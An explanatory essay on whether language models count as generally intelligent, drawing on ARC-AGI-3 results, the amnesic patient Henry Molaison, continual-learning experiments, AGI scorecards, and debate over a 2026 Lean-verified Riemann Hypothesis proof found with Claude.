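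Astra's score is strong evidence that a language model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar, predictable game from little interaction, often more efficiently than people do. It is much weaker evidence that the model could learn "any skill a human can", because the games cover only a small and fairly orderly part of what people learn. A better test would include some randomness, use a format new to developers, and run before anyone had time to build practice games. Some informal attempts already exist. For example, OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that involves a lot of chance and came out after the model's training data ends. However, the game is a sequel, and players had written about the original for years.

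## Amnesia and frozen models: intelligence without new lasting learning

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game while playing it, but playing did not change its weights. Unless the software around the model saves notes, it will start the same game tomorrow without anything it learned today. If intelligence requires lasting learning, this is a serious gap. The best-known human evidence on whether it does comes from a man who lost most of his ability to learn lastingly in an operation.

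### Henry Molaison

Henry Molaison, known in scientific papers as H.M. until his death in 2008, had epilepsy so severe that he could not work. On 1 September 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less disabling, but Molaison could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without improving and reread magazines without finding them familiar. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Brenda Milner, he could not remember having eaten.

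His intelligence scores went up:

| When tested | Intelligence quotient | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|
| August 1953, before the operation | 104 | |
| April 1955 | 112 | 67 |
| 1962 | 118 | 64 |
| Age 44 | 116 | |
| Age 71 to 72 | 112 | |

An average person scores about 100 on either scale. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, suggest that he did better after the operation because he had fewer seizures. Before it, he sometimes had 12 minor attacks in a two-hour testing session. The last two scores come from *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, which argues that he had some problems with language, though other researchers found his language essentially normal.

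D.C., a doctor on whom Scoville also operated, was another such case. After the operation he had an IQ of 122 and a memory quotient of 70. He drew a dog and an elephant for Milner, and half an hour later did not recognise the drawings as his own.

### What Molaison could still learn

Molaison could keep a three-digit number in mind for several minutes, but lost it as soon as his attention moved. AAAS's *The Nature of Amnesia* puts his short-term memory at about 30 seconds. That was enough for conversation, and he could rephrase complicated sentences and understand jokes that depended on a double meaning.

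Molaison could also learn a rule and then switch to a new one. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which to use. The examiner says only whether each choice is right, and changes the rule without warning after ten correct choices in a row. In 1962 Molaison completed all six stages in 84 cards (the minimum is 60). Afterwards he thought he had used the same rule throughout. He made unusually few errors from sticking to an old rule, and Milner and colleagues think his amnesia probably helped, because he quickly forgot a method that had stopped working.

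Some of H.M.'s new learning did last. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made about 30 errors on his first attempt, five or six on his tenth, and almost none by the third day, though he never remembered having done the task before. He kept the skill for nearly a year.

He even picked up a few facts. He could draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after the operation, and in 1968 he knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated, but not who had succeeded him. In *Evidence for Semantic Learning in Profound Amnesia*, O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004) tested him on people who had become famous since 1953, and he knew a little about some of them. In *Puzzling Thoughts for H.M*, Skotko, Kensinger and colleagues (2004) used crosswords to find out whether he could attach new facts to old ones. He could, for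 example, connect Jonas Salk with polio, a disease he had known about before the operation. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, recalls in PBS's *The Man Who Couldn't Remember* that when a nurse mentioned his friend Suzanne from Boston, he replied "Corkin", though he didn't really know who she was.

### What his case shows

Molaison's case is strong evidence that people can remain intelligent after losing most of their ability to store new facts and events. After his operation, he still understood jokes and discovered sorting rules from feedback.

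Molaison's case is much weaker evidence that intelligence can exist without any learning. He had spent 27 years acquiring language, arithmetic and general knowledge before the operation. Someone who had never been able to retain anything would not have the language to answer an intelligence test. Molaison also kept learning after the operation. He could learn within a task for as long as he concentrated on it, and across days if the skill was physical or he had a great deal of repetition. After his death, researchers found that about half of his hippocampal tissue had survived, which may account for some of what he retained.

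Molaison's rising scores are also less impressive than they look, because ordinary intelligence tests don't measure whether someone can remember what they learned the day before. They consist of questions that draw on old knowledge and puzzles that take a few minutes. Someone who holds the learning view can reasonably say that Molaison lost an important part of general intelligence that the test was not designed to measure.

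### What a frozen model keeps and loses

Developers usually finish training a language model before they release it, and then everyone uses the same fixed weights. When a user types a message, the model turns each token into a set of numbers that influence everything it writes afterwards. So if the user defines a new word or corrects a mistake, the model can use that information for the rest of the conversation. When the conversation ends, the software can discard those numbers, and the weights remain unchanged.

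Such a model resembles Molaison in that its knowledge of the world mostly stops at the date when its training text was collected, as his mostly stopped in 1953. In April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953, and much later he had great difficulty defining words that had entered the dictionary after 1965. But a model can keep a whole book in its prompt, while he forgot a three-digit number if somebody changed the subject. He also got better at mirror drawing over three days, whereas a frozen model can't improve at anything from one conversation to the next without outside help.

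The usual remedy is to keep notes. Software saves some text from a conversation and puts it into a later prompt. This works well for an address or a customer's preferences, but it differs from learning. A person or program has to decide what to write down, the software has to find the right note at the right time, and the model has to read it again each time. Notes can also hold only what someone can put into words, and nobody could have given Molaison his mirror-drawing skill in writing.

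A model with room for a million tokens could hold everything an employee heard and read in about 47 working days, based on Patel's estimate that people take in 2,000 words an hour, or about 21,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. It could not hold a year's worth, and it would have to process all of the material again whenever it needed any of it, unless someone paid to store the results.

Whether notes count as learning depends partly on whether the system includes them. The model alone has learnt nothing, but with its notes it can do something tomorrow that it could not do today. Chollet's definition applies to whole systems, so it would give this some credit. Testers mainly need to measure how much the notes help with new cases. A note that a client wants short emails may improve hundreds of emails, whereas a record of one corrected spreadsheet may help only with that spreadsheet.

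### Ng's argument that intelligence doesn't need learning

In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) uses a frozen model to argue that learning ability is not part of intelligence. He defines intelligence as "the ability, given entities exemplifying a concept, to generate entities exemplifying the same concept". An entity can be almost anything, including an image, an action, or a problem with its solution. Under this definition, a model is intelligent with respect to a studio's animation style if, given frames from the studio's films, it can produce new frames that judges can't distinguish from the originals.

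Ng measures how well the system does by the largest difference that any judge can find:

$$\Delta = \sup_{f \in F}\,\Big|\,\sigma\big(\{f(x) : x \in S\}\big) - \sigma\big(\{f(x') : x' \in \hat S\}\big)\Big|$$

- $S$ is the set of original examples and $\hat S$ is the set that the system produced.
- $F$ is the set of judges, who may be people or programs. Each judge $f$ gives every item a number from 0 to 1.
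- $\sigma$ combines one judge's numbers into a single score, for example by averaging them.
- "sup" picks out the judge with the largest gap between the two scores.

The system counts as intelligent with respect to the concept if $\Delta$ is no larger than a chosen tolerance, $\varepsilon$. Suppose one judge gives the real frames an average score of 0.90 and the model's frames 0.84, while another gives 0.80 and 0.70. The largest gap is 0.10, so the model passes if the tolerance is 0.15 and fails if it is 0.05.

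Ng considers a language model that reliably solves some kind of problem, with its weights fixed and all randomness removed from its answers. He says this system clearly cannot learn, but is still intelligent within that domain because its solutions are as good as ever. On his account, learning is a change in $\Delta$ over time. He separates what a system can do at one moment from its capacity to become competent at new things, and says that Chollet's definition measures the second. A system could be very good at one and poor at the other.

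The distinction is useful, but the argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the definition. If intelligence means doing something well now, a system that does it well now is intelligent by definition. Ng applies the definition consistently and counts a simple program for solving calculus problems as highly intelligent in its narrow field. He also accepts systems that rely on memorised answers, so Block's enormous look-up table would qualify. Intelligence within a domain is still much less than general intelligence, which he says would require a wider range of concepts.

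The example also doesn't remove as much learning as Ng thinks. Removing randomness only makes the model give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. A frozen model can still read three examples of an invented plural, work out the rule and apply it to a fourth word. Ng's own definition seems to require this ability, since a system must produce new examples of a concept from the examples it receives. If the concept is unfamiliar, the system can do that only by learning something from those examples.

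The cases of Molaison and the frozen model therefore both suggest that intelligence can survive without much lasting learning. But both could still learn in the short term, and it is hard to see how anything could handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks without that.

### Learning a job

Patel made the practical case for lasting learning in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He thought they did a middling job, but he was more bothered that they didn't get better. A human editor notices what the audience likes, thinks about what went wrong last time and picks up small improvements, whereas he could only keep rewriting the model's instructions.

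He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody will learn to play that way, however good the instructions become.

Patel found that models could learn within a session. When he was writing an essay with one, its first suggestions were poor, but they got better after he rewrote several paragraphs and showed it the results. That progress was lost when the session ended. He didn't expect summaries of a session to solve this outside fields like programming, where most of what matters is already text. Even in programming, a coding assistant had undone an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He put even odds on AI being able to learn any office job as easily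 as a person by 2032.

Molaison's working life supports Patel's main point that being intelligent is different from being able to learn a job. After his father died in 1967, Molaison worked on weekdays at a state rehabilitation centre, where one of his tasks was mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames. Milner and colleagues report that after six months he couldn't describe the work, the building or the route there. His seizures also limited him, but his amnesia helps explain why he could not have held most ordinary jobs despite his above-average IQ.

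Still, a lot of paid work doesn't depend on learning over months. A translator may need only the document, a glossary and a few earlier translations. Better use of text also helps models more than Patel's saxophone comparison suggests. Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarising older material nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games are short and have exact rules, so they are much easier to summarise than an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy.

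Companies can also collect records of a model's mistakes and use them to train the next version. In that sense, a series of models does learn from work. But the improvement arrives months later, goes to everyone, and may not include what one customer spent an afternoon explaining.

### A score for each of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* tested lasting memory directly, as part of an assessment that gave GPT-5 a total of 57 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They took their ten abilities, each worth 10 points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of studies of how scores on different mental tests correlate. Most of the method describes tasks and gives examples, so anyone can try them on a system and grade the results by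 hand.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

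Most adults can do the storage tasks without effort. For example, the tester might ask the system for the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel it read the day before, or a balance sheet in the format they discussed earlier in the week. Neither model scored any points on these tasks, so the whole 30-point improvement came from other abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject long prompts and document search as substitutes for lasting learning. They call these "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. Long prompts take a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they argue that the method fails when a task builds up days or weeks of context. Searching a database helps a model find facts, but it doesn't give the model a growing memory of its own experience. They suggest adding a small set of weights that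 training would keep adjusting as the system worked.

The score of zero therefore depends partly on a decision about what to count. A tester who allowed saved notes would presumably have given some credit for remembering an address. But excluding notes is reasonable if the aim is to compare the model with an adult's unaided memory, since psychologists don't let people use notebooks in memory tests either.

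The total score is harder to defend. Reynolds objects that testing a system once and adding up the results treats intelligence as a flat checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 per cent while having a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores. Averaging differently does not raise the storage score, because all three of its parts were zero. It stayed at zero when *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* recalculated the scores for each ability.

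It is misleading to describe the models of 2025 as intelligent adults with amnesia, because they had many other gaps. Had Molaison performed excellently on everything else, he might have scored about 90, with nearly all the missing points for storage. GPT-5 was missing 43 points, and only 10 of them were for storage. It also scored zero on adapting to feedback, for which the example is the card-sorting test that Molaison passed in 1962. Some of these gaps have probably narrowed, since succeeding at ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to infer rules from feedback.

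People sometimes use the phrase "well-educated adult" without applying the test that goes with it. Aguilera Briones points out that this is partly why the claim he examined, that current systems are already AGI, is appealing. Its standard sounds demanding, but a system can meet it by doing well on many tasks instead of the full range.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence at about the human level. Anyone who holds this view has to address the objections that models learn slowly and don't retain what happens to them.

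One can answer the first by separating an ability from how it was acquired. A person who took ten years to learn Russian may speak it as well as someone who took two, and nobody would say that the slower learner doesn't really know Russian. This is right about abilities a system already has, but less convincing about general intelligence, which includes doing well at tasks one was not prepared for. If these two people next needed to learn Polish for a job, the difference in how quickly they learn would matter a great deal.

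Molaison's case answers the second objection. He was plainly intelligent even though he couldn't form new lasting memories, so a system can be intelligent without that ability. But his case doesn't show that such a system has reached human level, because his condition was a severe disability, and nearly every adult can remember what they learnt last week.

So the disagreement depends partly on which people we compare AI with. If an AI needs only what we would require before calling a person intelligent, the lack of lasting memory shouldn't disqualify it. If it has to match what healthy adults can usually do, it needs lasting learning, or notes that work well enough to replace it. Under OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, the lack of lasting learning matters only to the extent that it stops the system from doing that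 work.

### Changing the weights after training

Continual learning means lasting learning after training, while a system is in use. A developer can train a model further on each day's conversations, but the same weights store many pieces of knowledge, so changing them to add something new can damage what was there before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured the damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They used a model with a large bank of memory entries, only a few of which are active for any given token. When the model learnt new facts, they updated only the entries that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. They compared this with adjusting all the weights, and with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Then they tested the model on general knowledge questions it had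 been able to answer before:

| How the model learnt the new facts | Fall in its score on the older questions |
|---|---|
| Adjusting all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Adjusting only selected memory entries | 11% |

A model that had scored 40 on the older questions would score about 4 after the first method and about 36 after the last. All three methods taught the new facts about equally well. The LoRA result is a problem for the suggestion in *A Definition of AGI* that a model might store its experiences in, for example, a LoRA module. Keeping the added weights separate from the original ones does not prevent forgetting if the model uses both together.

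*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses models' ability to learn well from their prompts. One copy of the model has a worked example in its prompt and acts as the teacher. Another copy attempts the task without the example, and training moves its answers towards the teacher's. Training on its own attempts disturbs the model's existing abilities less than copying someone else's text word for word. In experiments, a single model learnt several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

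These experiments suggest that freezing a language model's weights is partly a choice, not a fixed limit. A company that let the weights change for each customer would have to store a separate set of changes for each one and keep checking that every altered model was still safe and reliable. That is a good commercial reason to prefer notes, even if learning through weight changes works.

These experiments are still far from matching how an employee learns in their first year. The researchers chose the facts and skills, prepared the examples and decided when the model should train. A new employee gets a confusing mixture of instructions, gossip, mistakes and complaints, and has to work out what is worth remembering.

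## The Riemann Hypothesis: a proof found with a general-purpose model

In November 2026 a mathematician and a language model proved the Riemann Hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The model was Claude, which Anthropic sells for general use, so people immediately began arguing about what the proof implied for general intelligence.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which become rarer further along the number line. Of the first 100 whole numbers, 25 are prime, but of the first million only 78,498 are, or 7.8 per cent. A standard formula estimates 78,628 for the first million, about 130 too many. The hypothesis limits how large such errors can get. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function:

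$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

The sum settles on a value only if the real part of $s$ is above 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to other complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of $s$ is exactly 1/2. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and a larger real part makes the wave grow faster. If all the real parts are 1/2, the error in the estimate for primes up to $x$ is less than

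$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for every $x$ above about 2,700. At a million, the limit is about 550. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes this kind of control over the count as the best possible.

### What the computers checked

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page letter saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. He did not publish an ordinary paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

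A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from basic axioms and earlier steps. Programmers have also written kernels in other languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Within a day, the Lean community and the contributors to Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, had run several kernels on the proof. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" in it.

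Nobody had to read the proof's 17 million lines, but someone had to read the final theorem, because Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in a file but not that the statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib's version is short enough for a mathematician to check by eye: if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked that this was what Alpöge had proved, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

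| Possible flaw | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is not the Riemann Hypothesis | Sutherland compared it with Mathlib's definition | They match |
| The proof assumes something unproved | Sutherland and Rubinstein listed its axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The kernel has a bug | Several groups ran independently written kernels | All accepted the proof |
| The files contain code that could deceive the checker | The Lean and Mathlib communities checked an inert export | Accepted |

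On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, about 230 times shorter than the original. All six kernels that Rubinstein ran accepted it.

After these checks, the theorem could be false only through an extraordinary coincidence of errors, but the checks do not explain why it is true. With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, which still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people understanding to count as one. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics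 is for, but a poor reason to doubt Claude's ability, because finding a correct argument is difficult whether or not anyone can follow it yet.

### Who did what

In a letter quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge traces the proof to a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar but easier problem. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that was zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero 20 times over, there can be at most 50 solutions. Calculus can detect the repeats, because the polynomial's derivatives are zero there too. This is hard to adapt to whole numbers, which have nothing quite like a derivative.

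Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. A chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, replaced the repeated zeros. Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to $X$, the chain should have length $\sqrt{X}$, or 1,000 when $X$ is a million. Alpöge says that tens of contributions like this one amazed him, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

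He works for the company that sells Claude, and this is his own account. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". This makes his account more credible, because he is unlikely to have supplied mathematics he doesn't understand. But according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he has not released his prompts or said how much computing power he used, so outsiders cannot tell how specific his directions were or how many other approaches failed.

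Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because the work needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. When someone at Anthropic had earlier asked Claude about the hypothesis, Claude failed to resolve it but found a new related result. This supports Marcus's claim only weakly, because the version of Claude, the effort and the ideas available may all have been different for the later proof.

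Marcus adds that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician. This is a good objection to the claim that superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level) has arrived, but not to the claim that AGI at about human level has. A doctoral student who needs a supervisor to choose a promising approach still has general intelligence.

Reports also disagree about how long the work took. The New Indian Express says a month, while Marcus says "a period of months". The timeline in Alpöge's letter begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about Stepanov determinants, and ends 41 days later with the generalised hypothesis. He had already been working with Claude on other mathematics for months, and after leaving Harvard in 2014 he told an interviewer that he dreamed of solving this problem. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What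 Happens Now?* (2026) also reported an AI proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. The 41 days were therefore the last stage of a longer effort and do not measure how fast Claude learns.

### Was it ordinary learning?

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Anthropic declined to comment and the announcement did not name the version of Claude. Outsiders therefore cannot connect the proof to a particular model's training. Lean proofs suit training by trial and reward because a computer can check each attempt. Claude may have practised on formal proofs, as DeepMind's AlphaProof did, but Anthropic has not said whether this version had.

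This would still count as ordinary learning, because the same methods teach a model to program or translate. There is no sign that anyone built a solver by hand for this one problem. But a general method can include an enormous amount of practice in one field, and the proof also drew on other people's earlier work. Alpöge brought years of experience in number theory, and Mathlib contains over two million lines of mathematics that at least hundreds of people had spent years writing. The result shows what a system can achieve with this help, but almost nothing about its sample efficiency.

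A rival manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may provide a human comparison. Masullo had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, he released an unfinished draft of about 940 pages that takes a completely different approach, and said it was not fit for submission. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a New York Times report that his former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called the draft credible and without major gaps. If the draft is right, one person will have reached the same theorem after reading a minute fraction of what a language model trains on, though he will have needed far longer than 41 days.

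Claude cannot have memorised the proof, as models are often suspected of doing with test answers, because nobody had one. But proving theorems was still a familiar kind of task. A savant who names the weekday for a date he has never considered also gives a new answer to a familiar kind of question.

### Musk's claim and LeCun's reply

Elon Musk, who is heavily invested in AI, said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. Suppose, using invented figures, that a superintelligent system would find such a proof with probability 0.9, and that a system strong mainly in mathematics would find it with probability 0.3 if an expert guided it. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so someone who had put the probability of superintelligence at 2 per cent should raise it to about 6 per cent.

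But that calculation leaves out Alpöge's choice of approach, which a superintelligent system should rarely need a person to make. If the probability of a proof that depended on his guidance is only 0.1 under superintelligence, the ratio falls to a third, and the result counts against Musk's claim. No outsider knows whether the guidance was necessary, so the proof is poor evidence for superintelligence, though it is an astonishing achievement.

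Yann LeCun replied with the example of a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV quotes the usual replies, which point to the teenager's earlier years of experience and the success of self-driving taxis. Both are relevant to how well machines drive, but neither explains why a superintelligent system would still be bad at housework.

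LeCun's argument is logically stronger than Musk's. Superintelligence is supposed to cover almost everything, so a clear failure at something most people can do is evidence against it, while one success is consistent with many kinds of system. But the failures LeCun cited were those of other machines. Claude does not control Waymo's cars, and he cited no experiment in which anyone gave Claude 20 hours of driving lessons. He also replied two days after the announcement, too soon for even a brilliant engineer to have built a robot. His examples are strong evidence against the idea that superintelligent systems have been at work for years, but weaker evidence about what the latest model could learn if someone connected it to a car.

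### A problem named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be dangerous, gave a different reason to take the proof seriously. In a post reproduced by Mowshowitz, he writes that people had singled out the Riemann Hypothesis for three decades as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Because people had chosen the problem beforehand, a sceptic can less easily say that it just turned out to be easy for machines, as they could about the several well-known problems that AI systems had already settled in 2026.

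Suppose there are 100 famous open problems. A system with only a narrow mathematical talent has a 1 per cent chance of solving each, a much more capable system has a 20 per cent chance, and the results are independent. The figures are again invented.

| Result (invented figures) | If much more capable | If narrow | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves at least one of the 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
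| Solves the one named beforehand | 20% | 1% | 20 |

A narrow system will probably solve some problem, and people will write about whichever one it solves. Choosing the problem in advance removes this advantage. It also removes the effect of unreported failures, since everyone can see whether somebody has proved the Riemann Hypothesis.

The argument is sound, but it is much better evidence of mathematical power than of general intelligence. A system that was superb at mathematics and mediocre at everything else might have had a 15 per cent chance of solving the named problem, compared with 20 per cent for a general system, a ratio of only 1.3. People chose the problem because it was extremely hard, and a hard problem in one field does not test breadth. Understanding AI notes that Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagined an AI turning the solar system into a computer to prove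 the hypothesis. The actual proof needed far less than that, so people may have been wrong about what kind of machine could find it.

Critics had also named tests in advance. Driving was a standard example of slow machine learning well before November. Anyone who gives extra weight to tests named in advance should apply that weight equally to the ones that machines still fail.

The proof surprised people. Yudkowsky says that a week beforehand forecasters still expected it in 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their predictions. Tao had speculated in October that people and AI might manage it by 2050. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 per cent. But the size of the surprise doesn't show how strongly the proof favours one explanation over another. If forecasters thought a proof in 2026 was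 very unlikely for both general and specialised systems, seeing one should change their view of how fast AI is improving at mathematics, but it wouldn't help them work out which kind of system produced it.

### Where answers can be checked

Marcus thinks the success may not extend far beyond mathematics, because Lean and Mathlib have no equivalent in medicine, business or robotics. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which led to little else. Understanding AI similarly suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

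A checker helps so much because it stops small errors from accumulating. Suppose someone wrote the 76,000-line version of the proof and got each line right 99.99 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of a flawless proof would be

$$0.9999^{76{,}000} \approx 0.0005$$

or about one in 2,000. With Lean, the writer finds out that something is wrong, repairs it and tries again. A developer can use the same signal as a reward during training. Somebody planning a wedding gets no such signal until the day itself, and a bad decision may be impossible to undo.

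The project offers some evidence that the model's exceptional ability depended on having a checker. Claude helped to complete an argument that Lean could check, but when Alpöge asked it to explain the proof in ordinary prose, which only a reader can judge, it produced 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty". The evidence is imperfect, because a person might also struggle to explain 17 million lines of code, and Rubinstein found AI systems useful for his much shorter guide.

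Yudkowsky largely agrees with Marcus about the mechanism. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He worries that this includes making AI better at building AI, since a developer can measure whether a change improved a model. He and Marcus therefore differ mostly over how much important work has a reliable test. Programming has only partial tests, because software can pass every one and still be badly designed. Experiments can test a scientific hypothesis, but many take months and give noisy results.

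More success in mathematics will not settle the question. A few days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI separately announced proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of computational problems, are different, which resolved a conjecture from 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that these proofs were also in Lean. They are good evidence that the Riemann proof was not a single lucky result, but they are not evidence of ability in areas outside mathematics, such as contracts, medicine or weddings.

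The likelihood test would distinguish a general system from a mathematical specialist far better with a result from a field without a checker than with another theorem. Both systems might prove the hypothesis, but the specialist would be much less likely to run a small business well for a year. Success in business would be less famous and harder to score, since customers and competitors also affect profits.

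### A different kind of superhuman?

Claude could use Lean to confirm that an argument was correct, much as AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to determine who had won. Whether Claude's performance was superhuman is harder to judge, because it produced the proof with one of the best-prepared people in the world, while AlphaGo Zero could beat every human player by itself.

The larger difference is that Claude, unlike a network trained on Go, also does many other kinds of work. Deep Blue is a poor comparison for the same reason: it only played chess, so its victory could not have come from a general ability. Claude's proof might have come from one, because translating between distant branches of mathematics draws on wide reading and on skills that Claude also uses in other work.

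But the evidence for Claude's breadth comes from that other work, which predates the proof. A developer could combine a Go program and a language model into one system that would be superhuman at Go and competent at many other things, without either ability helping the other. To show that the proof came from general ability, researchers would need to know whether training on unrelated subjects improves a model's mathematics, and whether mathematical training improves its work elsewhere. They could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the mathematical practice, then comparing how quickly each learns a new task unrelated to proofs. Anthropic has published no such comparison for the model that Alpöge used.
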